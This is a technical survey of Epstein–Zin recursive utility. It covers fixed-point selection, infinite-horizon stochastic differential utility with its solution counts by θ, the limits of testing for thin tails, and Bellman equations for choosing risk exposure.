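Some economists instead rank the solutions and choose the smallest or the greatest. In Christensen's theorem, the stable solution is also the smallest v, which is the most favourable solution when γ is above 1 but the least favourable when γ is below 1. Whether the stable solution is the smallest or the greatest therefore depends on how one writes the recursion, and the rule is appealing because it picks the stable solution.

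Becker and Rincón-Zapatero (2021), in *Thompson aggregators, Scott continuous Koopmans operators, and Least Fixed Point theory*, construct the least value by iterating upwards from a lower bound. Their slides, *Recursive Utility and Thompson Aggregators* (2018), explain the idea with the additive model, where the sum of the first payoff, then the first two, and so on, rises towards the infinite sum. The least value extends this construction to recursions that are not additive, and includes only what some finite number of payoffs can account for.

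Bloise and colleagues acknowledge that the least value can be read as a limit of finite plans, yet they recommend the greatest because an agent usually has to choose a plan. Some stationary policy, a rule based only on the current state, always achieves the greatest value. There may be no such policy for the least value, and the policy that appears optimal can fail to achieve it.

In one of their examples, an agent has a stock x of at most 1, consumes z and keeps the rest. The recursion is

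v(x) = max over z of z + min{v(x−z), 1 + ½v(x−z)}.

The least solution is v(x) = x. At this solution the agent is indifferent between consuming now and later, so consuming nothing today looks optimal. But if it does this every day, it never consumes anything, and the least utility of that plan is zero.

The greatest solution, which in this example is v(x) = 2 + x, avoids this trap, and under it the agent should consume everything at once. But it also gives a value of 2 to an agent that has nothing and will never receive anything, because 2 = min{2, 1 + ½·2}. No finite plan that ends with nothing could produce this value. The agent has it today only because it will have the same value tomorrow. Bloise and colleagues recommend the greatest value on the condition that every utility consistent with the recursion is a legitimate objective, and that condition is hard to accept here. The failure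 of the policy at the least solution is a real problem for planning, but a planner can avoid it by checking what a policy delivers instead of changing the objective.

Neither the lowest nor the highest solution matches the finite-horizon limit at every elasticity ψ. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak define infinite-horizon utility as the limit of the values of finite plans whose last period counts only that period's payoff. With β = 0.95, the value in the last period is 0.0025 times the payoff if ψ = 2 and 20 times the payoff if ψ = 0.5. As the horizon lengthens, the values rise if ψ is above 1 and fall if ψ is below 1, so their limit is the lowest solution in the first case and the highest in the second.

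The direction changes because the constant payoff's extra solutions lie above the obvious value when ψ is greater than 1 and below it when ψ is less than 1. Always taking the greatest solution would fail for ψ = 2, where there is none unless one first imposes an upper bound, and always taking the least would fail for ψ = 0.5. The finite-horizon limit gives the obvious value in both cases, so it is a better general rule than either. At ψ = 1, however, the plan needs a positive terminal value, because a terminal value of zero makes every earlier value zero.

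### The open case

Uniqueness in Bansal and Yaron's model remains open when ψ differs from 1. Economists usually set ψ above 1 in this model, and the ratio argument then fails because V_t/C_t has no upper bound. Today's payoff forces two solutions to be equal by contributing to today's value, but it contributes almost nothing when X_t is very high.

At ψ = 1, the second solution is log-quadratic, and its value goes to zero relative to the payoff when X_t is extreme in either direction. A second solution for ψ above 1 couldn't do this, because the value can't fall below a fixed fraction of the payoff. It would have to differ from the first solution mainly in states with very high expected growth. For ψ below 1 there is no such lower bound, so a value that goes to zero relative to the payoff in extreme states remains possible.

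## Continuous time and the dispute over mixed preference parameters

In discrete time, when ψ is above 1, the current period's payoff puts a positive lower bound on the value, which helps rule out second solutions. But this bound shrinks as periods get shorter. With ψ = 2 and β = 0.95 a year, it is 0.0025 times the payoff for yearly periods and about 0.00000002 times the payoff for daily ones. In continuous time, the usual setting of mathematical finance, the bound disappears, and uniqueness can fail in new ways. Researchers also disagree about whether an infinite stream has a meaningful value when γ and 1/ψ are on opposite sides of 1. They are on opposite sides when γ and ψ are both above 1, a common choice in asset pricing.

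### The backward equation

Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, replaced the one-period recursion with an equation of the form

J_t = E_t[∫_t^T f(C_s, J_s) ds + J_T].

C_s is now a rate of payoff. The aggregator f is the rate at which utility accrues, and it depends on the utility still to come. The additive model is the case f(C,J) = u(C) − δJ, where δ is the discount rate. J_T is known at the end date T, so one can solve the equation backwards from T.

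J is a utility index and not an amount of payoff. Risk normally adds a term proportional to the variance of changes in utility, but a suitable choice of index absorbs it, as Bensaid, Matoussi and Zariphopoulou (2026) explain in *Forward recursive aggregator systems and the forward Epstein–Zin recursive paradigm*. For Epstein–Zin preferences the index is J_t = V_t^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where V_t is the value in payoff units, as before. It ranks streams in the same order as V_t. When γ is above 1, J_t is negative and rises towards zero as V_t grows. Letting the period in the Epstein–Zin recursion shrink to zero gives

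f(C,J) = δ[C^(1−1/ψ)/(1−1/ψ) · ((1−γ)J)^(1−1/θ) − θJ].

The standard existence proof requires f to be Lipschitz in J, meaning that changing J by d changes f by at most Kd for some constant K. If two candidates agree at T and differ by at most d before then, substituting both into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most K(T−t)d at time t. After n substitutions the bound is (K(T−t))^n d/n!, which shrinks to zero because n! eventually grows faster than (K(T−t))^n. With K = 0.5 and ten years to go, the bound rises to 26d after five substitutions but falls to 0.02d after fifteen. So the equation has exactly one solution over a finite horizon, even without discounting.

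Epstein–Zin preferences don't meet this requirement. The slope of f in J is

δ[(θ−1)(C/V)^(1−1/ψ) − θ],

which is unbounded, because C/V can be arbitrarily large or small. When θ is below 1, however, the slope is never above −δθ. If one solution exceeds another at time t, the gap is then at most e^(−δθ(T−t)) times the expected size of the gap at T. Over a finite horizon the gap at T is zero, so the two solutions are equal.

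### An equation with no end date

An infinite horizon removes the known value J_T from which one works backwards, so a condition on the distant future has to replace it. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022), in *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. I*, use the discounted index D_t = e^(−δθt)J_t and require

D_t = E_t ∫_t^∞ δe^(−δs) C_s^(1−1/ψ)/(1−1/ψ) · ((1−γ)D_s)^(1−1/θ) ds.

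All utility now has to come from payoffs at finite dates, and the expected value of D_t has to go to zero. In this form the integrand never changes sign, so the integral is always defined, though it may be infinite. But the aggregator f above has terms of both signs. Herdegen and colleagues construct a riskless stream for which the positive and negative parts of the integral of f are both infinite, although the discounted equation has a finite solution.

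The number of solutions depends on θ.

| θ | Preferences | Solutions of the discounted equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0 | 1 lies between γ and 1/ψ | none |
| Between 0 and 1 | γ lies between 1 and 1/ψ | one for every stream, if infinite values are allowed |
| 1 | γ = 1/ψ | the additive sum |
| Above 1 | 1/ψ lies between 1 and γ | infinitely many for a non-zero stream that has a proper solution |

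A constant payoff of 1 shows where the differences come from. Its extra solutions in discrete time added a term Aβ^(−t), and in continuous time they become V_t^(1−1/ψ) = 1 + Ae^(δt). The discounted index is then

D_t = (e^(−δt) + A)^θ/(1−γ).

For positive θ, this goes to zero if A = 0 but not if A is positive, so the condition at infinity excludes every positive A. Negative values of A were impossible in discrete time because V^(1−1/ψ) would eventually become negative, but in continuous time D_t can reach zero and might stay there.

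When θ is between 0 and 1, D can't stay at 0 while the payoff continues, because the exponent 1−1/θ is negative and the integrand is infinite there. V = 1 is therefore the only solution. More generally, the bound on the gap between two solutions now shrinks as T grows, and since D_T goes to zero, the solutions must be equal. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2022), in *The infinite-horizon investment–consumption problem for Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility. II*, prove uniqueness and, by generalising the definition of utility, extend existence to every non-negative stream. With ψ below 1, for example, a stream that never pays anything has a utility of minus infinity. Their theorem needs no condition on tails because it allows infinite values, so it doesn't guarantee the finite value that a well-posed recursion requires.

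### Proper solutions when θ exceeds 1

When θ is above 1, the exponent 1−1/θ lies between 0 and 1. Setting D to zero at every date then makes both sides of the equation zero, whatever the stream pays. D can also be non-zero until some date T and zero from then on. For the constant payoff, this gives

V_t = (1 − e^(−δ(T−t)))^(1/(1−1/ψ)) for t < T.

With γ = 0.25, ψ = 2 and δ = 0.05, today's value is 0.15 if T is ten years away, 0.84 if it is fifty years away, and 1 if T is infinite. The stream pays 1 forever in every case, but a solution with finite T has value zero from T onward. Herdegen, Hobson and Jerome (2021), in *Proper solutions for Epstein–Zin Stochastic Differential Utility*, derive the same kind of family of solutions for an investor who keeps a constant share of wealth in a risky asset and consumes a constant share of wealth.

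Always taking the highest or the lowest solution doesn't work. If γ is above 1, zero is the highest possible utility, so taking the highest solution would give every stream a utility of zero, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them. If γ is below 1, zero is the lowest possible utility, and taking the lowest solution has the same effect.

Herdegen and colleagues instead select a "proper" solution, one that is non-zero whenever future payoffs are non-zero. With discounting, as *Portfolio Optimization under Transaction Costs with Recursive Preferences* (2024) states the definition, (1−γ)D_t must be positive at any t and in any state where

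E_t ∫_t^∞ e^(−δθs) C_s^(1−γ) ds > 0.

The economic rationale is that an agent shouldn't ignore everything it receives after some arbitrary date. For the constant payoff, only V = 1 is proper. Herdegen and colleagues prove that a proper solution exists for a very wide class of streams and is unique for a somewhat narrower one. The narrower class includes any stream that stays between two positive multiples of a constant-share investor's consumption, provided that investor's utility is finite, so payoffs can grow without bound. For such streams, the proper solution is also the one furthest from zero and the only one that stays between two positive multiples of the additive utility with the same γ.

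A finite horizon alone doesn't remove the ambiguity. If the terminal value is zero, zero is still a solution, so researchers usually add a small positive payoff at the end. Schroder and Skiadas (1999) let this payoff shrink to zero and claimed that the limit was the only solution. Herdegen and colleagues point out that the limit is a solution but not the only one. The difficulty doesn't arise in discrete time, because the last period's payoff gives the plan a non-zero value just before it ends.

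### Opposite signs when θ is negative

Suppose γ and ψ are both above 1, so θ is negative. Since 1−1/ψ is positive, the integrand in the discounted equation is positive, and so is the right-hand side for any stream that pays something. The left-hand side, D_t, is negative because it has the sign of 1−γ. If γ and ψ are both below 1, both signs flip, so the two sides still have opposite signs. Herdegen and colleagues conclude that the equation has no solution for any negative θ.

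Over a finite horizon, a terminal value can offset the payoffs' positive contribution and keep D_0 negative, but its own contribution has to grow with the horizon. Let the payoff be 1 forever, with γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and δ = 0.05, so θ is −27. The obvious value, V = 1, gives D_0 = −0.111. Over ten years, payoffs contribute about +81,046.2 to D_0, and the terminal value contributes about −81,046.3. Over twenty years, each contribution is about 59 billion in magnitude.

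Herdegen and colleagues compare this to an asset-price bubble. They define a bubble solution as one that satisfies the finite-horizon equation for every T but has the opposite sign to the flow of utility from payoffs. Additive utility can have such solutions too. If γ = 2, δ = 0.05, and the payoff starts at 1 and shrinks by 6 percent a year, the utility of the payoff, −1/C, is always negative and its discounted sum is minus infinity. Yet J_t = 5e^(0.06t) solves the equation for every finite T. This solution is positive at each date only because it is even larger later. A loose enough condition on the distant future would allow it.

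On this view, the apparent solutions for negative θ get their value from a distant future that never arrives. Herdegen and colleagues therefore argue that γ and 1/ψ must lie on the same side of 1. They also question the long-run risk research that builds on Bansal and Yaron, because it relies on γ and ψ both being above 1.

### The case for negative θ

The equation has a solution for these preferences when the plan has an end date. Xing (2015), in *Consumption investment optimization with Epstein-Zin utility in incomplete markets*, proves existence for negative θ over a fixed horizon with a terminal payoff, and shows that utility is concave. Aurand and Huang (2019), in *Epstein-Zin Utility Maximization on a Random Horizon*, extend existence and uniqueness to a horizon that ends at a random time, again with a terminal payoff. The random time need not have an upper limit, but the plan always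 ends, and the equation has a terminal value to start from.

For an infinite horizon, the discrete-time theorems also cover negative θ, including Borovička and Stachurski's growth-rate test. In fact, the algebra in Herdegen and colleagues leads to the same test. Suppose log payoff follows a Brownian motion with mean growth μ and standard deviation σ per year, and let m = μ + ½(1−γ)σ², which is the log of M. Among values proportional to the payoff, their finite-horizon equations have the positive solution

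V_t = C_t[δ/(δ − (1−1/ψ)m)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

exactly when δ exceeds (1−1/ψ)m, or in other words when Λ is below 1. This holds for negative θ as well as positive θ. With μ = 0.02, σ = 0.03 and the preferences in the last example, the value is 1.40 times the payoff. It is a bubble by their definition, but it passes the growth-rate test. The additive bubble fails the test, since its Λ is e^(0.06−0.05), or about 1.01.

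Whether a solution looks like a bubble also depends on the index. The discounted index can be written as

D_t = (e^(−δt)V_t^(1−1/ψ))^θ/(1−γ).

When θ is positive and there is no risk, D_t goes to zero exactly when the discounted quantity in brackets does. But when θ is negative, D_t grows without bound as that quantity goes to zero. Requiring D_t to go to zero therefore rules out V = 1 for a constant payoff of 1. The economic case for calling this value a bubble is weak, since a constant stream of 1 should be worth 1.

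Shigeta (2025), in *An economic interpretation and mathematical analysis of Epstein–Zin stochastic differential utility…*, argues that the problematic behaviour disappears after an order-equivalent transformation of the utility index, which changes the numbers but not the ranking of streams. One can see how this works by taking Z_t = V_t^(1−1/ψ) as the index for ψ above 1. If σ_s now denotes the volatility of Z at time s, the finite-horizon equation becomes

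Z_t = E_t[∫_t^T e^(−δ(s−t))(δC_s^(1−1/ψ) − ½(1−θ)σ_s²/Z_s) ds + e^(−δ(T−t))Z_T].

Payoffs contribute positively to a positive value, and risk appears as an explicit penalty. The terminal term no longer dominates. In the example where the value is 1.40 times the payoff, the term's expected size shrinks by about 4.3 percent for each year added to T.

With the constant payoff and a horizon of 100 years, halving the terminal value V_T multiplies the terminal index J_T by 512 but lowers today's value by only 0.4 percent. The choice of terminal value matters even less at longer horizons, although the terminal contribution to D_0 grows with T. With risk, Borovička and Stachurski's theorem gives the same conclusion when Λ is below 1 and the set of states is compact.

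### What each side requires of the distant future

The sign argument is correct, but it shows only that no solution exists if the expected value of D_t must go to zero, which is less than Herdegen and colleagues conclude. The discrete-time theorems don't impose that condition. They concern finite, positive solutions V within a stated class, and some also show that the effect of the starting guess vanishes. For a constant payoff and positive θ, V = 1 is a solution under both approaches, although the proper solution must still be selected when θ is above 1, so the approaches conflict only when θ is negative.

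Dropping the condition on D_t leaves open what should replace it. For negative θ and γ above 1, J = 0 satisfies every finite-horizon equation whatever the stream pays, and this solution corresponds to an infinite V. The solutions with positive A for the constant payoff also return. Melnyk, Muhle-Karbe and Seifried (2020) use a weaker condition, that e^(−δt)E[|J_t|] goes to zero. For θ outside the range from 0 to 1, they add a bound on J, which Herdegen and colleagues call hard to interpret. In payoff units, the bound means the value can never exceed the current payoff. It would exclude the growing payoff above, whose value is 1.40 times the payoff, and many other ordinary streams.

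Shigeta instead restricts the streams to a class for which utility exists. According to Tai (2026), in *Consumption and Investment in Incomplete Markets with Epstein–Zin Preferences in Infinite Horizon*, Shigeta constructs a maximal infinite-horizon utility as a limit of finite-horizon utilities. Shigeta then applies it to an investor's choice of consumption and portfolio, and shows that the standard candidate for the best plan is optimal under mild conditions. *Optimal Comfortable Consumption under Epstein-Zin utility* (2025) notes that Dang (2021) had also studied negative θ for a class of streams, in *Infinite Horizon Stochastic Differential Utility of Epstein-Zin Type*. For negative θ, there is still no counterpart to the theorem that assigns a value to every stream when θ is between 0 and 1.

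Much of the recent work on infinite horizons therefore keeps θ positive. Bayraktar and Lawless (2026), in *Infinite Horizon Optimal Consumption*, work with θ between 0 and 1, where each stream has a unique generalised utility. Their examples include a market with fat-tailed excess returns. *Optimal Consumption-Investment with Epstein-Zin Utility under Leverage Constraint* (2025) makes the same choice for the same reason. Tai also covers values of θ above 1, using proper solutions, in markets where interest rates, expected returns and volatility change over time. The state that drives these changes is unbounded, so the equation for the best plan may have several solutions. Tai constructs one by solving the problem on increasingly large bounded ranges of the state, with bounds that hold uniformly across them.

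Bensaid and colleagues avoid fixing an end date by constructing the agent's criterion forward from the present. The modeller then chooses the criterion's volatility, which in the backward equation is part of the solution. This approach allows preferences and the market model to change as information arrives, but the forward equations are ill-posed, and no general theorem establishes existence or uniqueness even for the simpler criteria without recursive utility.

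## Whether thin tails can be established from evidence

A recursion takes its expectation under the agent's own probabilities, so whether a value exists depends on those probabilities, not on how payoffs actually behave. Anyone who can read the agent's model can check its tails, but that doesn't show that the model is accurate. An agent that has to estimate its model can end up with a heavy-tailed distribution for growth even when true growth has thin tails.

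### Normal growth with an unknown variance

Suppose log growth g is normal and independent across periods, with a known mean μ and an unknown variance σ². A common prior for a variance is the inverse-gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to (σ²)^(−a−1)exp(−b/σ²) for positive constants a and b. After n observations the agent's beliefs still have this form, with a + n/2 in place of a and a larger b. Averaging the normal distribution over these beliefs gives the agent's prediction for next period's growth, a Student-t distribution with 2a + n degrees of freedom. When n is large, this distribution is almost normal near its center, but its tails still fall off only like a power of the distance from the mean.

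For a given variance σ², E[exp(kg)] is exp(kμ + ½k²σ²), which grows exponentially in σ². After n observations, the density of the agent's beliefs about σ² falls only like (σ²)^(−a−n/2−1) for large σ². Averaging E[exp(kg)] over those beliefs therefore gives infinity for every nonzero k. More data make the density fall faster, but an exponential outgrows every power, so the average remains infinite for any finite n. If the agent knew σ², growth would satisfy the thin-tail condition for every p below 2.

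The one-period certainty equivalent of growth is (E[exp((1−γ)g)])^(1/(1−γ)). When γ is above 1, the formula raises an infinite expectation to a negative power, so the certainty equivalent is zero. When γ is below 1, the power is positive and the certainty equivalent is infinite. The certainty equivalent is positive and finite only at γ = 1, where it equals exp(μ).

When γ is above 1 and ψ is at most 1, a certainty equivalent of zero makes today's value zero. When γ and ψ are both above 1, the only value comparable to the payoff is the lower bound that today's payoff sets. This value is finite and positive but does not depend on μ, so the agent is indifferent between fast and slow growth. When γ is below 1, the value is infinite if ψ is at least 1. If ψ is below 1, the value equals its upper bound, which also does not depend on μ.

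Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that expected utility with constant relative risk aversion, the power function of the additive model, is fragile in this way. Small changes in distributions or prior information can determine whether it exists. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, credits Geweke with the example and bases an argument about climate policy on it. He asks how much present consumption an agent would give up for one sure unit in the future. That amount depends on the expected marginal utility of future consumption, E[exp(−γg)], and is infinite for every positive γ, including γ = 1.

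The result holds for shocks of almost any shape, not only normal ones. Weitzman lets growth equal a mean plus an unknown scale times a shock, with a prior on the scale that decays as a power law. Even if the shock is bounded, predicted growth has power-law tails, because the width of growth's range is proportional to the unknown scale. Truncating the shock therefore doesn't thin the tails for an agent that is unsure of the scale.

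### Bounding the prior or the utility

One reply is to choose a prior that rules out very large variances. For large σ, the likelihood of n observations falls only like σ^(−n), so however much data the agent has, whether an exponential moment exists depends on how fast the prior falls. If the prior density of σ² falls exponentially, exponential moments exist only up to some order. If σ can't exceed a known bound, they all exist and growth satisfies the thin-tail condition. But if the true σ is above the bound, the agent will never learn this, because updating on data can't raise a probability of zero.

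Another reply is to bound utility, so that beyond some point further losses no longer matter. Weitzman does this by putting a floor under consumption, derived from what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. With γ = 2 and a statistical life worth 100 times annual consumption, the floor is 1 percent of current consumption. Replacing that figure with a value of civilisation of 1,000 times annual consumption lowers the floor to 0.1 percent. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the floor approaches zero, however many observations the agent has.

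Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution is important but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman (2009) replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He agrees that the infinity is easy to remove, by truncation, a special prior or a different utility function, but objects that the answer then depends on obscure details of how one removed it.

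The strength of this dependence varies with the amount of data. The table gives the one-period certainty equivalent of growth for γ = 10, μ = 0 and a Student-t distribution with a scale of 2 percent. With a = ½, four observations give 5 degrees of freedom and 49 give 50. If the agent knew that σ was 2 percent, the certainty equivalent would be 0.998.

| Restriction | 5 degrees of freedom | 50 degrees of freedom |
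| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Losses above 90% count as 90% | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Losses above 99% count as 99% | 0.16 | 0.998 |
| Losses above 99.9% count as 99.9% | 0.020 | 0.998 |
| σ is at most 50% | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| σ is at most 100% | 0.12 | 0.998 |

With 5 degrees of freedom, the bound decides the answer, as Weitzman argues. With 50, the bound makes no visible difference until it allows the payoff to shrink by a factor of about ten trillion in a single period. The unrestricted value is zero in both columns, so we can't infer from its failure to exist whether a sensible bound would matter. The worry is most serious when there are few relevant observations, as with the extreme warming that concerns Weitzman.

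### Why a hidden regime is different

Learning alone doesn't thicken tails this much. Suppose growth is normal in each of N regimes, the agent knows the mean μ_i and variance σ_i² of every regime, and it is unsure only which regime it is in. If it gives regime i probability π_i, then

E[exp(kg)] = Σ π_i exp(kμ_i + ½k²σ_i²).

This is an average of N finite numbers, so it never exceeds the largest of them, whatever the agent believes. Hidden-regime models such as Ju and Miao's therefore satisfy the thin-tail condition.

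In both cases the predictive distribution is a mixture of normals. With known regimes there is a largest variance, and learning only moves weight among variances the agent has already listed. With an unknown variance and an inverse-gamma prior, the mixture includes arbitrarily large variances, and their weights fall too slowly for exponential moments to be finite. The regime result also requires every regime to be thin-tailed. If the agent gives any positive probability to a model with Student-t growth, every exponential moment is infinite, which is a problem for very broad priors such as those over all computable models.

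An unknown mean is an intermediate case. Suppose σ is known and the agent's beliefs about the constant mean are normal with mean m and variance τ². Next period's log growth is normal with variance σ² + τ², and all its exponential moments are finite. But an error about the mean affects every period in the same direction, so log growth over n periods has variance nσ² + n²τ². If γ is above 1, the n-period certainty equivalent eventually shrinks like exp(−½(γ−1)τ²n²). For ψ below 1, this forces the value to zero, because the other terms change only exponentially in n. At ψ = 1, a finite value exists, and its log contains the term βm/(1−β).

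That term makes the value sensitive to news. With β = 0.95 and beliefs that carry the weight of 50 observations, a growth surprise of 1 percentage point raises the payoff by about 1 percent, and the upward revision of m adds another 0.37 percent to the value. Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer (2013), in *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium*, study this amplification for agents that prefer early resolution of risk. They find that when the parameters governing long-run growth, the variance of shocks or rare events are unknown, rational updating creates long-run risk in the agent's beliefs. *Equilibrium prices under hidden Markov fundamentals* (2026) combines Epstein–Zin preferences with learning about a hidden growth state. The stock price in that model is an increasing, convex function of the probability of high growth, which always lies between 0 and 1.

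### What a sample can show

An agent cannot avoid choosing a prior by testing the tails directly, because a finite sample cannot reliably distinguish normal growth from growth that very occasionally comes from a fat-tailed distribution. Suppose growth is normal except that, in each period, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it comes from a Student-t distribution. Every exponential moment is then infinite, but a sample of 1,000 periods has a 99.9 percent chance of containing no Student-t draw, in which case it is an ordinary normal sample. A test that wrongly rejects normal growth 5 percent of the time can therefore detect the Student-t component at most 5.1 percent of the time. For any fixed sample size, the gap between these two rates becomes negligible if the chance of a Student-t draw is small enough.

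Conversely, a Student-t distribution that is cut off far enough out has only finite moments, but its samples look the same as those from the full distribution. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) makes this point about losses with a very large but finite maximum, where the bounded and unbounded tails diverge visibly only near the maximum. So without further assumptions, data can't confirm or rule out thin tails.

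*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ruf and Ramdas, 2026) shows that, in general, a test can do better than chance exactly when the two sets of distributions, enlarged to include all mixtures and suitable limits, are a positive distance apart in total variation. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For thin-tailed and heavy-tailed growth, the distance between the enlarged sets is zero at every sample size.

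An older result limits how well the certainty equivalent can be estimated. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that if the class of possible distributions is broad enough, no test of a mean has more power than its false-alarm rate. This holds even if every distribution in the class has finite moments of all orders. The proof adds a rare component with an extreme mean, which can move the overall mean anywhere while leaving most samples unchanged.

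When γ is above 1, the certainty equivalent is a negative power of the mean of X = exp((1−γ)g). Because X is positive, a rare component can raise its mean without limit but can barely lower it, so the impossibility applies only to upper bounds on the mean. By Markov's inequality, the average of n draws exceeds 20 times the true mean at most 5 percent of the time. For γ = 10, the certainty equivalent is therefore, with 95 percent confidence, at most 20^(1/9), or about 1.4, times its sample estimate. No positive lower limit holds without assumptions about the tail, so an agent with γ above 1 can learn from data alone that its prospects are poor, but not that they are good.

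### Assumptions that make testing possible

Müller (2020), in *A More Robust t-Test*, avoids the impossibility by assuming approximately Pareto (power-law) tails, and notes that a known bound on the data would also work. *Testing Finite Moment Conditions for the Consistency and the Root-N Asymptotic Normality* (2020) uses a similar assumption from extreme value theory. The tail then depends on an index ξ, and a positive variable has a finite mean when ξ is below 1. The largest observations provide information about ξ.

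For recursive utility, the relevant variable is exp(|g|). If the tails of g fall like exp(−rx), the tail index of exp(|g|) is 1/r, and E[exp(k|g|)] is finite for k below r. The thin-tail condition requires this expectation to be finite for every k, so the index must be exactly zero, and we can't distinguish zero from a very small positive number using a finite sample. But a particular agent may need much less. An upper limit of 0.02 on the index would make the expectation finite for every k below 50, and an agent with independent growth, ψ = 1 and γ = 10 needs only k = 9. Even this weaker result depends on the assumption about tails, which already excludes Student-t log growth because exp(|g|) then has a tail heavier than any power law.

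*Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate* (2020) gives a test for whether a distribution has a light tail, with guarantees for finite samples. The hazard rate is the chance that a variable falls just above x, given that it is at least x, and the tail counts as light if this rate never decreases as x grows. The number of samples required depends on the assumed smoothness of the distribution. A tail that is light in this sense may still be too heavy for Christensen's theorem. An exponential distribution, for example, counts as light because its hazard rate is constant, but it has no exponential moments of high order.

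In *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026) measure how much one has to assume to construct a confidence interval. Their parameter, between 0 and 1, is small when rare, extreme observations account for most of the variance. Multiplying it by the sample size gives an effective sample size, which determines how short a valid interval can be. One has to assume a lower limit for the parameter, because they prove that one can't tell from the data when a shorter interval would be safe. In their hardest cases, with 200 observations and 95 percent confidence, the rare component makes up about 1.5 percent of the population, or about three observations per sample on average.

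### A certified model and an uncertain world

An agent could instead adopt a thin-tailed model and keep it regardless of the data. If the model is stationary, Christensen's theorem then guarantees that a value exists at unit elasticity, but not that this value is close to the one the agent would calculate if it knew the true process.

The error can be large even when the true process also has thin tails. Suppose an agent with γ = 10 models growth as normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 percent. The certainty equivalent is 0.998. Suppose the true process also has a one-in-a-million chance each period that the payoff falls by 99.9 percent. The thin-tail condition still holds for every p below 2, because the added loss has a fixed size. But the event adds 10^(−6) × 1,000^9, or 10^21, to E[exp(−9g)], which lowers the certainty equivalent to 0.005. After 1,000 periods there is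 a 99.9 percent chance that the event has never occurred, in which case the agent would have no reason from the record to change its model.

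## When the agent chooses its own growth process

The existence theorems take the payoff process as given, but an agent that chooses its actions has a possible payoff process for each policy it could follow. Even if each process has a finite value, these values may have no upper bound, and then there is no best policy.

### The Bellman equation

Let x be the current state, such as the agent's resources, and let a be an action available in that state. Together they determine today's payoff C(x,a) and the probabilities of tomorrow's state x′. The Bellman equation for Epstein–Zin preferences is

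v(x) = max over a of [(1−β)C(x,a)^(1−1/ψ) + β(E[v(x′)^(1−γ) | x, a])^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ))]^(1/(1−1/ψ)).

If we fix a stationary policy, each state has one action, so the maximum drops out of the Bellman equation, leaving the recursion from the earlier sections, which this literature calls the Koopmans equation. The Koopmans equation gives the value of that one policy, while the Bellman equation is supposed to give the value of the best one. Whether it does depends on three separate questions: whether each policy has exactly one value, whether the best value is finite, and whether some policy attains it.

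Taking a maximum doesn't remove a recursion's explosive solutions. *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting* (2020) gives a Bellman equation whose solutions include r/β^x for every real number r, although the only bounded solution is zero.

### Choosing an exposure to risk

Suppose an agent owns a stock of resources and receives a fixed share of it each period, so that its payoff grows at the same rate as the stock. It chooses an exposure w to a risky venture and keeps it constant. (Earlier sections used w for the ratio of value to payoff.) Log growth is normal with mean 0.1w − 0.02w² and standard deviation 0.2w. An exposure above 1 means that the agent borrows to invest. Risk-adjusted log growth is then

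log M(w) = 0.1w − 0.02γw².

With β = 0.95 and ψ = 2, a finite value exists when Λ is below 1, which here means log M(w) is below about 0.1026. The table gives the value of several exposures as a multiple of today's payoff.

| Exposure w | γ = 0.5, ψ = 2 | γ = 2, ψ = 2 | γ = 0.5, ψ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 64 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 1.15 | about 15,000 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| 1.25 | infinite | 6.3 | 8.0 |
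| 5 | infinite | 0.037 | 116 |
| 9 | 64 | 0.005 | 5.5 |

At γ = 0.5, every exposure between about 1.16 and 8.84 has an infinite value, so the agent can't rank them. The same problem arises under ordinary discounted expected utility. In fact, with ψ = 2, θ equals 1 and the agent maximises the discounted expected sum of the square roots of its payoffs. At w = 5, even after discounting, each term of that sum is 7.6 percent larger than the one before. If we compared plans that last n periods, w = 5 would have the highest value for every n, but that would be an additional criterion, since the infinite-horizon values are all equal.

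An agent can have infinite value and still be likely to do badly. At w = 8, mean log growth is −0.48, so the payoff shrinks towards zero with probability one. The expected square root of the payoff still grows by about 8 percent a period, because a few paths with enormous growth dominate the average.

At γ = 2, log M(w) peaks at 0.0625 when w is 1.25, so every exposure has a finite value. For this venture and ψ = 2, the dividing line is at γ of about 1.22. At unit elasticity,

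log(V/C) = 19 log M(w),

which is finite for every w. The best exposure is 2.5/γ, or 5 when γ is 0.5.

Log growth is normally distributed at every exposure in the table, so the thin-tail condition holds for every p below 2. Tail thickness therefore doesn't distinguish the finite values from the infinite ones.

### Where the failures come from

Bloise and colleagues show that multiple values come from the Koopmans equation, not the Bellman equation, and the proof is short. Suppose that every policy has exactly one value between two given bounds. Let g be a policy that is optimal at the greatest solution of the Bellman equation, so this solution is g's value. Applying g's Koopmans equation to the least solution can't give a higher result, because g can't do better there than the best action. Repeating this step gives a decreasing sequence whose limit is a value of g no higher than the least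 solution. But g has only one value, so the greatest and least solutions are equal.

The converse doesn't hold. The Bellman equation can have a single solution even when some policy has several values, because that policy may never be optimal.

The proof depends on bounds that hold for all policies. Bloise and colleagues show that without such bounds, a single policy of infinite value can leave the Bellman equation with no solution. At γ = 0.5 and ψ = 2, the exposure w = 5 is such a policy. Any solution would have to be at least as large as that policy's infinite value.

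The Bellman equation can also fail to have a solution when the Koopmans equation for every policy is well posed. Suppose the agent may choose only exposures w below the threshold near 1.16. Each exposure then has exactly one value comparable to the payoff, but these values rise without limit as w approaches the threshold, so the Bellman equation has no solution.

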